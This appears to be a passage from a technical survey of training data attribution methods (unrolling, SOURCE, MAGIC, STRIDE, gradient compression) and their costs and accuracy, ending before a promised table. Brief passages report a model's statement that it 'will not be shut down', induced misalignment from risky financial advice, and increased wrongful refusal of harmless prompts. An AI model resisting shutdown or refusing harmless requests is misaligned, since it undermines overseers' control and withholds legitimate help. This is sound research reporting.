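Unrolling uses the path of training itself. It treats the whole run as one long calculation and asks how a small change in an example's data weight would have carried through every later step. The run on the straight line in reverse order, which visits (3, 7), then (2, 3), then (1, 2), is short enough to follow by hand. With a step size of 0.05, each step is

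w_new = w + 0.1 · a · x(y − wx)

where a is the data weight of the example at that step. The calculation goes backward from the final slope of 1.874:

| Step | Slope before the step | Rate of change of the step with a | Share that survives to the end | Influence on the final slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third, (1, 2) | 1.86 | 0.014 | 1 | 0.014 |
| Second, (2, 3) | 2.1 | −0.24 | 0.9 | −0.216 |
| First, (3, 7) | 0 | 2.1 | 0.54 | 1.134 |

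Each later step on an example with input x multiplies any earlier change in w by 1 − 0.1x². The step on (2, 3) therefore multiplies the change from (3, 7) by 0.6, and the step on (1, 2) multiplies it by 0.9, which leaves 0.54 of the change, or 1.134. Unrolling predicts that removing (3, 7) gives w = 1.874 − 1.134 = 0.74, exactly where a run without the point ends. The prediction is correct because it accounts for the later steps, which subtracting only the point's own step ignored.

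For a network, computing each row of this table requires the full set of parameters at that step, and a long run has too many steps to store them all. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling* (Bae, Lin et al., 2024) presents SOURCE, a method that needs only a few saved models, or checkpoints, because it divides the run into a few segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each one.

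After a segment of K steps with average step size η, about e^(−ηKσ) of an earlier change remains in a direction with curvature σ. This fraction is less than 1% if ηKσ is 5 and about 90% if it is 0.1. With a single segment, SOURCE reduces to roughly the damped inverse-Hessian formula with λ = 1/(ηK), so damping, originally introduced as a fix, corresponds to training for a limited time.

SOURCE's separate segments are useful when a developer trains in stages. If the wrong doses came from the general corpus and the developer then trained on a curated medical set, SOURCE can estimate how much of the early effect remained after the second stage. In tests by Bae, Lin and colleagues, SOURCE predicted the effect of retraining without groups of examples better than earlier methods did, especially for models trained in stages or stopped early. It averages over possible batch orders, so it doesn't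 reproduce the path of one specific run.

### MAGIC and REPLAY

Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, gets its exact influence functions from an algorithm called REPLAY, which does for a network what the table does for the straight line. REPLAY computes a metagradient, a gradient taken back through the entire run:

1. Compute how the chosen output depends on the final parameters.
2. Recover the state of training before the last step, and the batch of examples that the step used. The state includes the parameters and anything else the training program tracks, such as running averages of past gradients.
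3. For each example in the batch, compute how its data weight affected the step and, through it, the chosen output. Add the result to that example's total.
4. Compute how the output depends on the state before the step.
5. Go back one more step and repeat until the start of the run.

At the end, each example's total is its exact τᵢ. If an example appeared in several passes over the data, its total includes a contribution from each pass.

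REPLAY saves only some training states and recomputes the others by rerunning training from an earlier saved state. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), which introduced it, explains that this can recover any state when training is deterministic. REPLAY saves the state at the start of each of k equal segments, then reruns the last segment and saves the starts of k smaller segments inside it, and so on until it reaches single steps. A run of N steps requires saving on the order of k × log_k(N) states and running the equivalent of 1 + log_k(N) full trainings. With 1,000 steps and k = 10, that is about 30 states and four trainings. *GUILD* (2026) uses MAGIC to estimate how each recorded demonstration affects a robot's performance in the setting where it will work.

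An exact slope is useful only if f is smooth, so that doubling a small change in a data weight roughly doubles its effect. Ilyas and Engstrom note that many standard training procedures aren't smooth and have to be modified first. Their workaround is to train for a few hundred steps and treat the resulting model as the starting point, but then MAGIC can't attribute anything to the data used in those steps.

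### How well MAGIC predicts retraining

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC in the single-model setting on three models:

- A small image classifier trained from scratch on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with 50 test images as questions.
- GPT-2, a language model with 125 million parameters, fine-tuned on 4,608 passages from Wikipedia, with 50 test passages.
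- Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on roughly 300,000 examples of instructions and answers, with 32 questions from a multiple-choice exam. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones alone.

With 1% of the data dropped, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 on Gemma-2B. Ilyas and Engstrom compared MAGIC with TRAK and with EK-FAC, a version of the inverse-Hessian formula that approximates the curvature. The better of these two scored 0.25 on CIFAR-10, and neither did better than guessing on Gemma-2B. MAGIC also got the size of the changes right, whereas the other methods' predictions were so far off that Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale them to fit on the same plot.

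Part of that gap may come from the choice of test, which gives higher scores to methods that predict effects specific to one seed. A method designed to predict the average of many runs can't do this. But MAGIC's scores are so much higher that the older methods are clearly no substitute when the question is about one particular model.

Chen and colleagues, including Ilyas, later tested MAGIC on more questions and seeds. On CIFAR-10, it scored 0.91 with 1% of the data dropped and 0.78 with 5% dropped. For a 92-million-parameter language model fine-tuned on short stories, it scored above 0.99 at both levels. The fine-tuning set had only 2,048 examples, so dropping 1% meant dropping about 20.

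Ilyas and Engstrom also found that the scores fell as they dropped more data, up to 20%, and attributed this to curvature in f. The three-step run shows how this happens. MAGIC exactly predicts the effect of removing any single example from that run. For removing (3, 7) and (2, 3) together, it predicts 1.874 − 1.134 + 0.216 = 0.956, but a run with only (1, 2) ends at 0.2. MAGIC adds the separate influences, so it can't account for how removing (3, 7) changes the effect of (2, 3). In the original run, (2, 3) pulled the line down because (3, 7) had pushed it too high, but without (3, 7) it would have pushed the line up.

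The effect of removing the developer's S may be harder to predict than the effect of these random removals, even if S is a tiny fraction of T, because the pages with the wrong dose all train the model on the same error, and removing one changes what the others contribute. The formula handles additions and substitutions in the same way as removals, but Ilyas and Engstrom report tests only of removals.

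MAGIC's accuracy also depends on the kind of run. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch and found MAGIC accurate over stretches of 100 steps but close to chance over a full run. Within the accurate stretches, the ranking of individual examples barely carried over to another seed, with a rank correlation of at most 0.09. The pattern across kinds of data did carry over. For instance, worked examples and basic arithmetic facts were consistently more influential than their share of the data would suggest. A claim that a text tends to cause a behaviour should therefore rest on results for groups of examples.

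### When only the final weights are available

Someone who downloads an open model usually has no checkpoints, seed or record of the data order. They therefore cannot run REPLAY, and they lack the checkpoints SOURCE needs for more than one segment. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2025) addresses this case. It redefines the goal as measuring how sensitive the finished model is to a training example, instead of what the example did during the original run.

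Their standard for measuring sensitivity is to continue training from the final weights with and without the example, adjust the result, and average it over repetitions. The adjustment is needed because more training changes a model even if the data stay the same. They show that existing gradient-based methods all approximate this procedure in different ways. Methods that use only gradients were sometimes very accurate, but got worse as the further training went on. Influence functions were steadier but, to the researchers' surprise, less accurate.

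For a short list of suspect documents, the best choice is to run the further training itself, despite the compute it takes. Ranking a whole corpus that way would take too many runs, so a reasonable first pass is to compare gradients and then run further training on the highest-ranked documents. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) describes another shortcut, which adjusts the finished model in two opposite directions and ranks training examples by how much their loss differs between the two versions. All of these methods require the text of the candidate documents, which many developers don't release. A low score also doesn't prove that a document had no influence, since the document may have shaped the model early in training even if the finished model is no longer very sensitive to it.

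### Whether attribution gives the altered model

Attribution doesn't return the altered model, and Chen and colleagues' notation makes the reason visible. They arrange the influence of n examples on k questions in a table Y with one row per question and one column per example, and write it as

Y = VᵀJ

Each column of J lists how every parameter would change with one example's data weight. Each column of V lists how one question's output depends on every parameter. Multiplying the two keeps only the part of the parameter change that affects the k chosen questions. Many different altered models would give the same outputs on those questions but different outputs on everything else.

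This difficulty doesn't appear in the straight-line example because that model has only one parameter. If attribution gives a fall of 0.943 in the prediction at x = 2, dividing by 2 gives the fall in w, which determines the whole model. For a line y = wx + b, the same result would determine only the change in 2w + b. The developer would need a second prediction to find both parameters, and a network has billions of parameters.

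In principle, a developer could recover J by treating each parameter as an output and attributing it separately, but this would require one replay per parameter. Differentiating forward through training can find the combined parameter change for a chosen S much more directly. Both methods give a first-order answer, so for the straight line without (3, 7) they would give w = 1.903 instead of the correct w = 1.6.

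Conversely, a working A(S, S′) does yield attribution, as Dar expects. Comparing M′ with M gives the full effect of removing an example, including any curvature. A can also remove a group of examples at once, which gives their joint effect, so it would give the effect of removing (3, 7) and (2, 3) together without error.

Each call to A gives the effect of one example or group on any number of questions, while each MAGIC replay gives the effect of every example on one question. To rank a million documents on 100 questions, a developer would need a million calls to A or 100 replays. A suits a developer who already suspects a particular document, but one who has only a strange answer to explain needs a replay.

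The implication also depends on how closely M′ has to match the retrained reference. If A guarantees outputs only to within 0.01, and removing one document changes the output by 0.0001, the comparison can't distinguish that change from A's error. If A guarantees only that M′ comes from the right distribution of models, each call includes random variation from a new seed. With a standard deviation of 0.02 between runs and a true effect of 0.0002, the developer would have to average 10,000 calls to reduce the standard error to the size of the effect. A procedure could therefore be accurate enough to produce a replacement model for a product but too imprecise to trace an answer to a single document.

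## Choosing which examples to remove or replace

The procedure A(S, S′) needs someone to supply S. For the medical records this is easy, because the developer can search the corpus for the patients' names. For the wrong dose, the developer may have only a complaint about the model's answers, and must first find the pages behind them. The search has five steps:

1. Write queries, meaning prompts with completions that show the behaviour.
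2. Score the corpus against those completions with an attribution method.
3. Choose the unit to remove, which could be a token (a word or part of one), a document or a whole source.
4. Set a cutoff that turns the scores into a candidate S.
5. Retrain a small model without S, and compare it with one retrained without the same amount of random text.

### Writing the queries

A single query rarely captures a behaviour. *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) looked for the training text that makes language models produce toxic output. It averaged the gradients of many toxic completions and scored the training data against that average. Completions written by the target model were tried first, but too few were toxic and they lacked variety. Completions from a published benchmark worked better.

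*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, found the same problem. Fewer than 100 unsafe examples were hidden among 10,000 harmless conversations, and each method was scored on how well it ranked the unsafe ones first, with 1 being perfect. On one dataset, LESS, which compares the directions of gradients, scored 0.724 when the queries used reference answers, but 0.006, about the same as guessing, when they used the model's own unsafe answers. The obvious approach of putting the model's wrong answer in the query may therefore produce a useless ranking.

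Queries also need contrasting examples. Coalson and colleagues noticed that high-scoring documents were often full of punctuation and common words, which help a model write any sentence. They subtracted the average gradient of non-toxic completions to cancel this effect. In the wrong-dose example, the developer could subtract the average gradient of drug questions that the model answers correctly.

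Attribution may be unnecessary when a behaviour is visible in the text. When Jiao and colleagues added polite refusals of unsafe requests to the harmless data, LESS's average score on a model with 8 billion parameters fell from 0.627 to 0.372, because the refusals resembled the unsafe examples in style. The score of Wildguard, a classifier that detects harmful text, fell only from 0.827 to 0.817.

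### Tokens, documents or sources

Removing a whole website is simple, but it discards everything useful on the site. Removing individual documents is more selective, though it can still discard a long page because of one wrong number. A language model's loss on a document is a sum over its tokens, so a developer can also split the document's influence score into one score per token.

Scoring individual tokens can reveal evidence that a document average hides. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* fine-tuned models on invented facts, so the documents that taught each fact were known. In one test, 50 documents taught each fact and an equal number of decoys imitated the wording of the queries. A simple gradient method that averaged over all tokens recovered 1% of the right documents, but after two changes it recovered all of them.

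One change was to average only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. The other was to replace the usual loss, −log p, with the negative log-odds, −log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the model's probability for the correct token. The gradient of the usual loss is 1 − p times the gradient of the negative log-odds. At p = 0.99 this factor is 0.01, so the tokens a model has learned best, which would include a memorised wrong dose, contribute very little to the gradient of the usual loss.

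Coalson and colleagues trained Pythia-160M, a model with 160 million parameters, on a billion tokens of web text, then removed the documents with the highest toxicity scores and retrained from scratch. Removing up to 10% of the documents cut toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half cut it by 33%, but perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, worsened by 21%, and accuracy on a word-prediction test fell by 13%.

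They then switched to selecting individual tokens. Taking the highest-scoring tokens didn't work well, so they ranked documents by how many of the top 1% of tokens each contained and how high those tokens scored. They went down this list, selecting the high-scoring tokens and their immediate neighbours, until they had 2% of all tokens. During training they penalised the model for giving these tokens a high probability. Toxicity fell to as little as a tenth of its level under ordinary training, and the model stayed fluent.

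The comparison suggests that selecting whole documents is a wasteful way to reduce toxicity, but it doesn't isolate the effect of selecting tokens instead, because the successful method also used contrasting queries, a new selection rule and a penalty. Coalson and colleagues justify the penalty by arguing that a model can still learn from toxic text that removal misses. The experiment they cite removed documents, so it doesn't show how well removing the selected tokens would have worked.

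Because of the penalty, the result also doesn't fit the definition of training set localization. Removing the toxic tokens would set their data weight to 0, but Coalson and colleagues set it to −1. This trains the model to avoid S, so it may differ from a model that never saw S.

### Why a ranking is not yet a removal set

Suppose two pages give the same wrong dose in the same words. Removing either one changes little, because the other still teaches the error. Removing both may correct the answer. The straight-line model shows the size of this effect if the training set contains several copies of (3, 7) beside (1, 2) and (2, 3):

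| Copies of (3, 7) | Slope with all copies | Fall after removing one | Fall after removing all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.071 | 0.471 | 0.471 |
| 2 | 2.174 | 0.102 | 0.574 |
| 10 | 2.295 | 0.004 | 0.695 |

With two copies, the effects of removing each one separately add up to 0.205, but removing both lowers the slope by 0.574. With ten copies, the sum is 0.040, and the effect of removing all ten is about 17 times larger. These are exact results of removing and refitting, so a more accurate attribution method would not help.

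Copies also make a cutoff less reliable. A unique page with an effect of 0.01 would rank above all ten copies, although the copies together have a far larger effect. A cutoff that selects five of the ten would lower the slope by just 0.035. The developer should therefore group near-identical pages before scoring and test each group as a whole. Scoring again after a first removal also helps, since a copy that scored low among ten has an effect of 0.471 once it is the only one left.

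Repeated content in real training data is harder to group because the wording varies. In the experiments with invented facts, TRAK recovered about 0.9 of the right documents when each fact had one document, but less than 0.1 when each fact had 50 differently worded documents. EK-FAC's share fell from 0.70 to 0.45.

### Text that states a fact and text that influenced the model

Filling S with every page that states the wrong dose can still miss the text that most affects the answer, as Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) show in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They gave language models prompts such as "Carleton College is located in the following country" and compared two ways of finding the training text behind the answer. BM25, a standard search formula, ranks passages by the words they share with the query. TrackStar, their own method, compares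 gradients.

BM25 was better than TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages had more influence on the model's answer. Chang and colleagues measured influence by training the finished model for one step on a retrieved passage and recording how much the probability of the right answer rose. Many of TrackStar's passages never stated the fact and instead strengthened general expectations about a type of relation, a common entity or a name. For instance, a list of American colleges could make "USA" a likelier answer to a question about where Carleton is, even if the list doesn't include Carleton. The passages that stated the fact and those that influenced the answer overlapped more as models grew and trained on more data.

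The one-step test measures what a passage adds to a finished model, so it is only indirect evidence about removal. Jiao and colleagues tested removal itself. They took factual questions about 20 entities and changed half of the training examples for each to a wrong answer, such as Canada in place of Italy. They fine-tuned three models on the result and kept the held-out questions that a model answered with the planted error in all five of its runs. For each entity, they then removed the ten examples that a method ranked highest and retrained. The table gives the share of answers that still contained the planted error:

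| Method | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (shared words) | 17.9% | 22.2% | 27.3% |
| Similarity of internal representations | 13.3% | 28.3% | 20.2% |
| Similarity of gradient directions | 12.7% | 10.2% | 1.0% |
| LESS | 12.4% | 14.8% | 23.0% |
| EK-FAC | 15.5% | 14.8% | not run |

Gradient similarity beat both simpler searches on every model, and on the largest model it removed almost all of the errors. The other attribution methods beat the simpler searches less consistently. The test did not include random removal for comparison. A particular trained model always got the test questions wrong, and some of those answers might have changed after any retraining.

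In another of their tests, on true facts, BM25 found 87% of the supporting examples for the 8-billion-parameter model within its top 50 results, and LESS found 4%. Retraining without BM25's top ten examples left the model answering 39% of the questions correctly, compared with 29% without LESS's top ten, so LESS's examples influenced the answers more. A developer who must delete a patient's records needs the text that contains them, regardless of how much it influences the model. To correct a wrong answer, the developer should search for both text that states the answer and text that influences it, then retrain to test which to remove.

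### Testing the set by retraining

Retraining can show that removing a plausible S doesn't change the behaviour. In July 2026, Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, ran the whole procedure on seven behaviours of a chat model, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid. They scored about 25,000 fine-tuning examples with a language model judge, a classifier on internal activations, and attribution methods including EK-FAC. They then removed the highest-scoring 10% or 25% and retrained a version of the model that takes less compute to train.

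For most behaviours, removing the selected examples worked no better than removing random ones. Fewer than 0.2% of the documents combined "valid" with words such as "feeling" or "concern", yet removing 10% of the data did not make the model validate feelings less often. Refusing harmful requests was the only behaviour that filtering reliably removed.

In a control experiment, both scoring methods identified bad examples better than chance. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones, and training on this mix made the model give misaligned answers to unrelated questions 18.7% of the time. The 6,000 examples the judge selected for removal included 97% of the bad ones, and removing them reduced the rate to zero. The 6,000 that EK-FAC selected included 71% of the bad ones, and removing them reduced the rate to 12.2%, slightly below the 13.9% after random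 removal.

Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned most of the seven behaviours in earlier training, and that fine-tuning only brought them out. Fine-tuning on coding problems alone also produced them, though some less strongly, which supports this view. If they are right, no choice of S within the fine-tuning data would remove these behaviours, and the developer would have to search the earlier data as well.

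Using a small model reduces the compute needed for the test, but the developer should retrain it with several random seeds. In DATE-LM, comparing internal representations identified unsafe examples almost perfectly for the largest model. After Jiao and colleagues removed the 30 examples this method ranked highest, the retrained model gave fully unsafe answers to 74% of one set of harmful requests, up from 60% before removal. Deleting unsafe examples is unlikely to have caused the increase, so variation between training runs may be larger than many of the differences between methods.

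### Rewriting instead of removing

A substitution also requires replacement examples, S′. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* tests whether influence scores help to choose which examples to rewrite. The target behavior is abstention, declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. The paper uses 300 such questions as queries and ranks 64,000 fine-tuning examples with EK-FAC. It then takes 1,600 examples (2.5% of the data) from each end of the ranking and tries three changes: deleting them, doubling their weight, or keeping the question and replacing the response with a stock refusal. It retrains four models from the same starting points with the data in the same order.

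Deletion and doubling had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting worked much better. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained:

| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Top of ranking rewritten | Bottom of ranking rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
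| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

Rewriting influential examples beat rewriting random ones in all eight comparisons, by about 2 to 16 percentage points. The effect generally grew as the number of rewritten examples increased from 800 to 3,200. Rankings from the smallest model also beat random selection on the other three models, so a developer may be able to choose S with less compute by using a small model.

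The models improved, but they also declined more questions that they should have answered. In a second experiment, on refusing harmful requests, rewriting the top-ranked examples lowered OLMo2-7B's score on a test of harmless prompts that a model may wrongly refuse from 0.516 to 0.252. Rewriting random examples left it at 0.504.

Rewriting the lowest-ranked examples, whose original responses discouraged abstention, gave the largest gain in three of the four models. This makes sense because rewriting an example helps most when the original encouraged the wrong behavior. The developer should therefore use the substitution formula to score each old page together with its replacement.

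These results may not carry over to a corrected dose. The model can learn the same general habit from every stock refusal, but it has to learn a particular number from the corrected pages, despite any uncorrected pages that remain. In DATE-LM, where half of the examples for each entity were wrong, the largest model gave the planted answer to 44% of held-out questions and the true one to 37%. A correction that misses half of the bad pages could lead to a similar mix of answers.

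### What a developer may conclude from a score

Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, separate five questions that a single influence score can seem to answer at once. Applied to the wrong dose, they look like this:

| Question | Evidence the developer needs | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Which data contributed? | Attribution scores for a stated behaviour and a stated change to the data | Whether the same data will matter in a later training run |
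| What might explain the contribution? | A reading of the top pages that considers rival explanations, such as shared drug names | Whether the model really depends on that feature |
| Does the relationship predict new cases? | Correct predictions for pages that played no part in forming the explanation | Whether changing the data would have the predicted effect |
| Does changing the data help? | A controlled comparison that checks the dose and the model's other abilities | Whether the explanation was right, and whether the change works elsewhere |
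| How do the data shape the computation? | A separately tested account linking the pages to the model's internal workings and its answer | Which data policy would be best in future |

The developer can answer the questions in any order. A change can help even if nobody knows why, and the fourth question matters most for a repair. An influence score is evidence only about the first question, and only for the change it estimates, because removing, reweighting and replacing a document are different interventions.

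Matlin and colleagues also apply the questions to *IF-GUIDE*. Its experiments support the claim that penalising the chosen tokens reduces toxicity. But the tests on larger models reused the same token positions in the same text, so they don't show that the selection rule would work on a new corpus, or that it would beat a low-compute toxicity classifier once the compute needed to calculate the scores is taken into account.

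## Why attribution is hard to scale

To find out where a model got a wrong dose, the developer has to search the model's pretraining corpus. Most of the accurate attribution results so far come from small models or small fine-tuning sets. On a full corpus, attribution scores may take too much computing or storage to produce, and the scores that a developer can produce may still fail to predict the effects of retraining. A bigger budget mainly helps with the first problem.

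### The cost for a billion documents

For a model with 8 billion parameters, each document's gradient has 8 billion numbers and takes 16 gigabytes at 2 bytes per number. The gradients for a corpus of a billion documents take 16 exabytes, or 16 million terabytes. Multiplying each gradient by a random matrix, as TRAK does, can shorten it to 65,536 numbers. The full set then takes about 131 terabytes, which a large company can easily store.

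Storing the gradients is a bigger obstacle than computing them. Training already computes a gradient for every document, so computing them again takes about as much compute as one pass of training. But attribution requires each document's gradient separately, not just the sum over each batch that training uses. A developer who doesn't store these gradients has to repeat the pass for each new set of questions.

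The inverse-Hessian formula also needs the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix that describes the curvature of the loss. For this model, the full Hessian has 8 billion rows and 8 billion columns, or 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, and storing it would take 128 exabytes.

Computing an exact metagradient avoids the Hessian but takes the equivalent of several training runs per question. For a run of 100,000 steps, REPLAY with k = 10 stores about 50 training states and reruns the equivalent of six trainings. With k = 100, it stores about 250 states and reruns the equivalent of 3.5 trainings. AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, keeps two running averages alongside every parameter. At 4 bytes per number, one state of this model takes 96 gigabytes, and 250 states take 24 terabytes. A hundred questions would require the equivalent of at least 350 trainings.

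Because a replay takes this much compute, a developer who already has a particular S in mind should retrain instead, and use replays only when S is unknown. The developer can also run fewer replays by adding up the losses on many prompts about the same wrong dose and running one replay on the total.

### Compressing gradients and curvature

Most of a language model's parameters belong to linear layers, which multiply a list of inputs by a table of weights. For one token, the gradient for such a table is the product of two lists, the layer's inputs a and the gradient g of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library that uses this structure to compare gradients without writing them out.

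Suppose one token has a = (1, 2) and g = (3, 1). Its gradient is a table with rows (3, 6) and (1, 2). A second token with a = (2, 1) and g = (1, 1) has a gradient with rows (2, 1) and (2, 1). Multiplying the matching entries of the two tables and adding the products gives 6 + 6 + 2 + 2 = 16. The short lists give the same answer, because the dot product of the two a lists is 4, the dot product of the two g lists is 4, and 4 × 4 = 16.

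A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has a gradient of 16.8 million numbers, while the lists for a 512-token document hold 4.2 million. The lists stop saving space once a document reaches 2,048 tokens. Comparing two documents through their lists also means comparing every token in one with every token in the other. The library therefore estimates whether the lists or the full gradient will need less arithmetic for each layer and operation. The choice doesn't change the scores, apart from rounding.

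Other methods rely on approximations. EK-FAC ignores curvature that links different layers and replaces each layer's curvature with two small tables, one describing the layer's inputs and the other its output gradients, plus a correction to their scale. For the layer above, this takes about 50 million numbers instead of 2.8 × 10¹⁴. EK-FAC builds the tables as if the inputs and output gradients varied independently. Kronfluence, a library that implements EK-FAC, doesn't reuse training gradients, so it needs another pass over the training data for new questions.

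LoGra shortens the two lists before multiplying them. If it reduces each to 64 numbers, the layer's gradient shrinks from 16.8 million numbers to 4,096, which the developer can store for later questions. This compression adds some random error to every comparison. TrackStar also compresses gradients, and it scales them to the same magnitude. The scaling keeps documents with unusually large gradients from dominating every ranking, but it discards information about how strongly each document affected the model.

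The random error from compression matters more as the corpus grows. When a random matrix compresses two unrelated unit-length gradients to 65,536 numbers each, their dot product typically changes from 0 to about 1/√65,536, or 0.004. Among a billion unrelated documents, the largest such error would be around six times that, or 0.023, if the errors follow a normal distribution. A document whose true similarity to the question is 0.01 could therefore rank below many unrelated ones.

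### Using a smaller model

Another way to save compute is to study a small proxy model and apply the result to the large one. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested whether changes to the training data affect small and large models in the same way. They trained language models of different sizes on ten data mixtures, such as books, Wikipedia and scientific papers, and compared the models' losses on six test sets.

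Proxy models with 57 million parameters closely tracked models with 760 million, and took 1/175 as much compute to train. Across training mixtures, the small model's loss explained 99% of the variation in the large model's loss on C4, a collection of web text, but only 65% on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. Proxies could be useful even when they answered no better than chance, because their loss still changed with the training data. The smallest proxies, with 40 million parameters, were less reliable on SQuAD and on a trivia test.

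This evidence supports using proxies to decide whether to include a whole source. It is weaker support for using them to predict the effect of removing a few thousand documents, which changes the data far less than replacing books with Wikipedia. Khaddaj and colleagues tested attribution itself only on image classifiers. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, computing TRAK scores with a model 1,000 times smaller lowered the LDS only slightly, from an already low 0.21 to 0.19. A proxy also can't be used to explain an answer that depends on something it never learned, such as the dose of a rare drug.

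### Testing groups of documents

*STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) does not use training gradients. It tests documents in groups, much as a medical laboratory pools samples from many patients to find the few who are infected. Suppose one of seven documents is responsible for an answer, and the developer tests three groups: documents 1, 3, 5 and 7; documents 2, 3, 6 and 7; and documents 4, 5, 6 and 7. If only the first and third groups affect the answer, document 5 must be responsible.

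If two documents could be responsible, documents 1 and 4 together might produce the same result, so the developer needs more groups. The number of groups needed to find k influential examples among n grows roughly in proportion to k × ln(n/k). For 50 influential examples among 11.4 million, this expression gives 617, and Dagli and colleagues used 1,000 groups in their largest setting. If 5,000 pages in the same corpus contributed to the model learning a widely repeated fact, the expression would give about 38,700.

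A direct test would retrain the model without each group. STRIDE instead leaves the model unchanged and trains a small correction for each group, which adjusts the model's outputs based on its internal activations. Each correction must improve predictions on its group's text and barely change those on other text. For a new question, STRIDE applies each correction, records how the loss changes, and looks for a small set of examples that accounts for all the changes.

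Dagli and colleagues tested this on language models trained from scratch. On the largest, which had 1.38 billion parameters and was trained on 18.2 billion tokens, STRIDE scored an LDS of 0.167 and took 9.9 hours on one graphics processor. LoGra scored 0.114, and the researchers estimated from its speed that a full run would take 52.3 hours. A simple comparison of text embeddings, which doesn't use the trained model, scored 0.128 in about three hours. STRIDE was the most accurate method in this test, but all the scores were low.

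The method's assumptions may partly explain the low score. Its corrections approximate the effect of training further on a group of examples, which can differ from the effect of removing that group before training. The calculation also assumes that examples contribute separately and that only a few matter. Duplicated facts can break both assumptions.

### Sharing replays among questions

Chen and colleagues tried to reduce the computation MAGIC requires. A replay can start from any weighted sum of questions, so they can use 50 replays to measure 50 mixtures of 500 questions. After each replay, a second calculation runs forward through training and shows how much of each question's influence scores the mixtures have captured. They then estimate every question's scores from the measured mixtures.

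The best mixtures depend on the purpose. Suppose two questions have unrelated influence scores, one with a total length of 10 and the other with a length of 1. Measuring only the longer one reconstructs the combined table with an error of about 10%, yet it says nothing about the second question. Chen and colleagues call the method that minimises this error MAGE. Their other method, SPELL, gives each question equal importance, which suits the LDS. The table shows the LDS for 500 questions when they removed 1% of the data:

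| Replays | Photographs (CIFAR-10) | Short stories |
|---|---|---|
| 50, each on one question | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| 50, shared by SPELL | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 100, each on one question | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| 100, shared by SPELL | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 500, one for every question | 0.91 | 0.995 |

Sharing replays across questions makes better use of a fixed amount of compute, but reducing the number of replays to a fifth still roughly halves accuracy. Accuracy also falls when the same number of replays must cover more questions. For the 8-billion-parameter model, 100 replays would still take as much compute as several hundred training runs.

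### How large the demonstrations are

Headline model sizes can mislead, because a method may run on a huge model but score very little data. The table compares the size of the model with the amount of data in some of the largest demonstrations:

| Method | Model | Data scored |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient methods in dattri-LLM | 110 billion parameters | 512 sequences, 262,144 tokens |
| EK-FAC | 52 billion parameters | Part of the pretraining corpus |
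| TrackStar | 8 billion parameters | Over 160 billion tokens |
| LoGra | 8 billion parameters | 1 billion tokens |
| STRIDE | 1.38 billion parameters | 18.2 billion tokens |
| TRAK on proxy models | Image classifier with 1 billion parameters | 50,000 photographs |
| MAGE and SPELL | 92 million parameters | 2,048 examples, about 1 million tokens |

Liu and colleagues' 110-billion-parameter test measured speed and memory on four graphics processors. TrackStar's search involved over 40,000 times as much work as that test, estimated roughly by multiplying parameters by tokens. The 52-billion-parameter result comes from *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*.

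Testing accuracy at these sizes is harder than producing scores, because the LDS requires many retrained models. Dagli and colleagues present their examples from models with 7 and 32 billion parameters as qualitative results. In one, they trace the 7-billion-parameter model's statement that it "will not be shut down" to advice for federal contractors during a government shutdown. The advice may have influenced the answer, or the method may have just matched the word "shutdown", and only retraining the model without the advice would settle which.

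Attribution can also be inaccurate when compute is not a constraint. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* tested methods on invented facts using a 4-billion-parameter model. On one task, LoGra, TrackStar and SOURCE recovered less than 35% of the right documents, regardless of how many documents taught each fact. On a second task, which taught rules for sorting objects, no standard gradient method exceeded 32%. Scoring with the negative log-odds also helped on another fact-tracing test, where it improved the retraining results of three methods by up to 4.9 times.

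### Errors from the optimizer and the step size

In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that a major cause of error in methods that follow the training run is the optimizer they assume. Many assume plain gradient descent, in which each step is proportional to the gradient, while most developers train language models with AdamW.

AdamW divides a running average of past gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. On the first step, the result is close to 1 or −1 for each parameter, whatever the size of the gradient. Suppose two examples in the first batch each contribute 1 to a parameter's gradient. Removing one reduces the total from 2 to 1, which would halve the step in plain gradient descent but leave it almost the same in AdamW. Later in training, removing an example also changes both running averages, so it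 affects steps that don't use the example.

Deng and colleagues derived a version of the calculation that tracks these averages, called AdamW-influence. To test it, they left one example out of a single step, continued the run, and measured the change in loss on held-out data. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects, at the largest and smallest step sizes they tried for each model:

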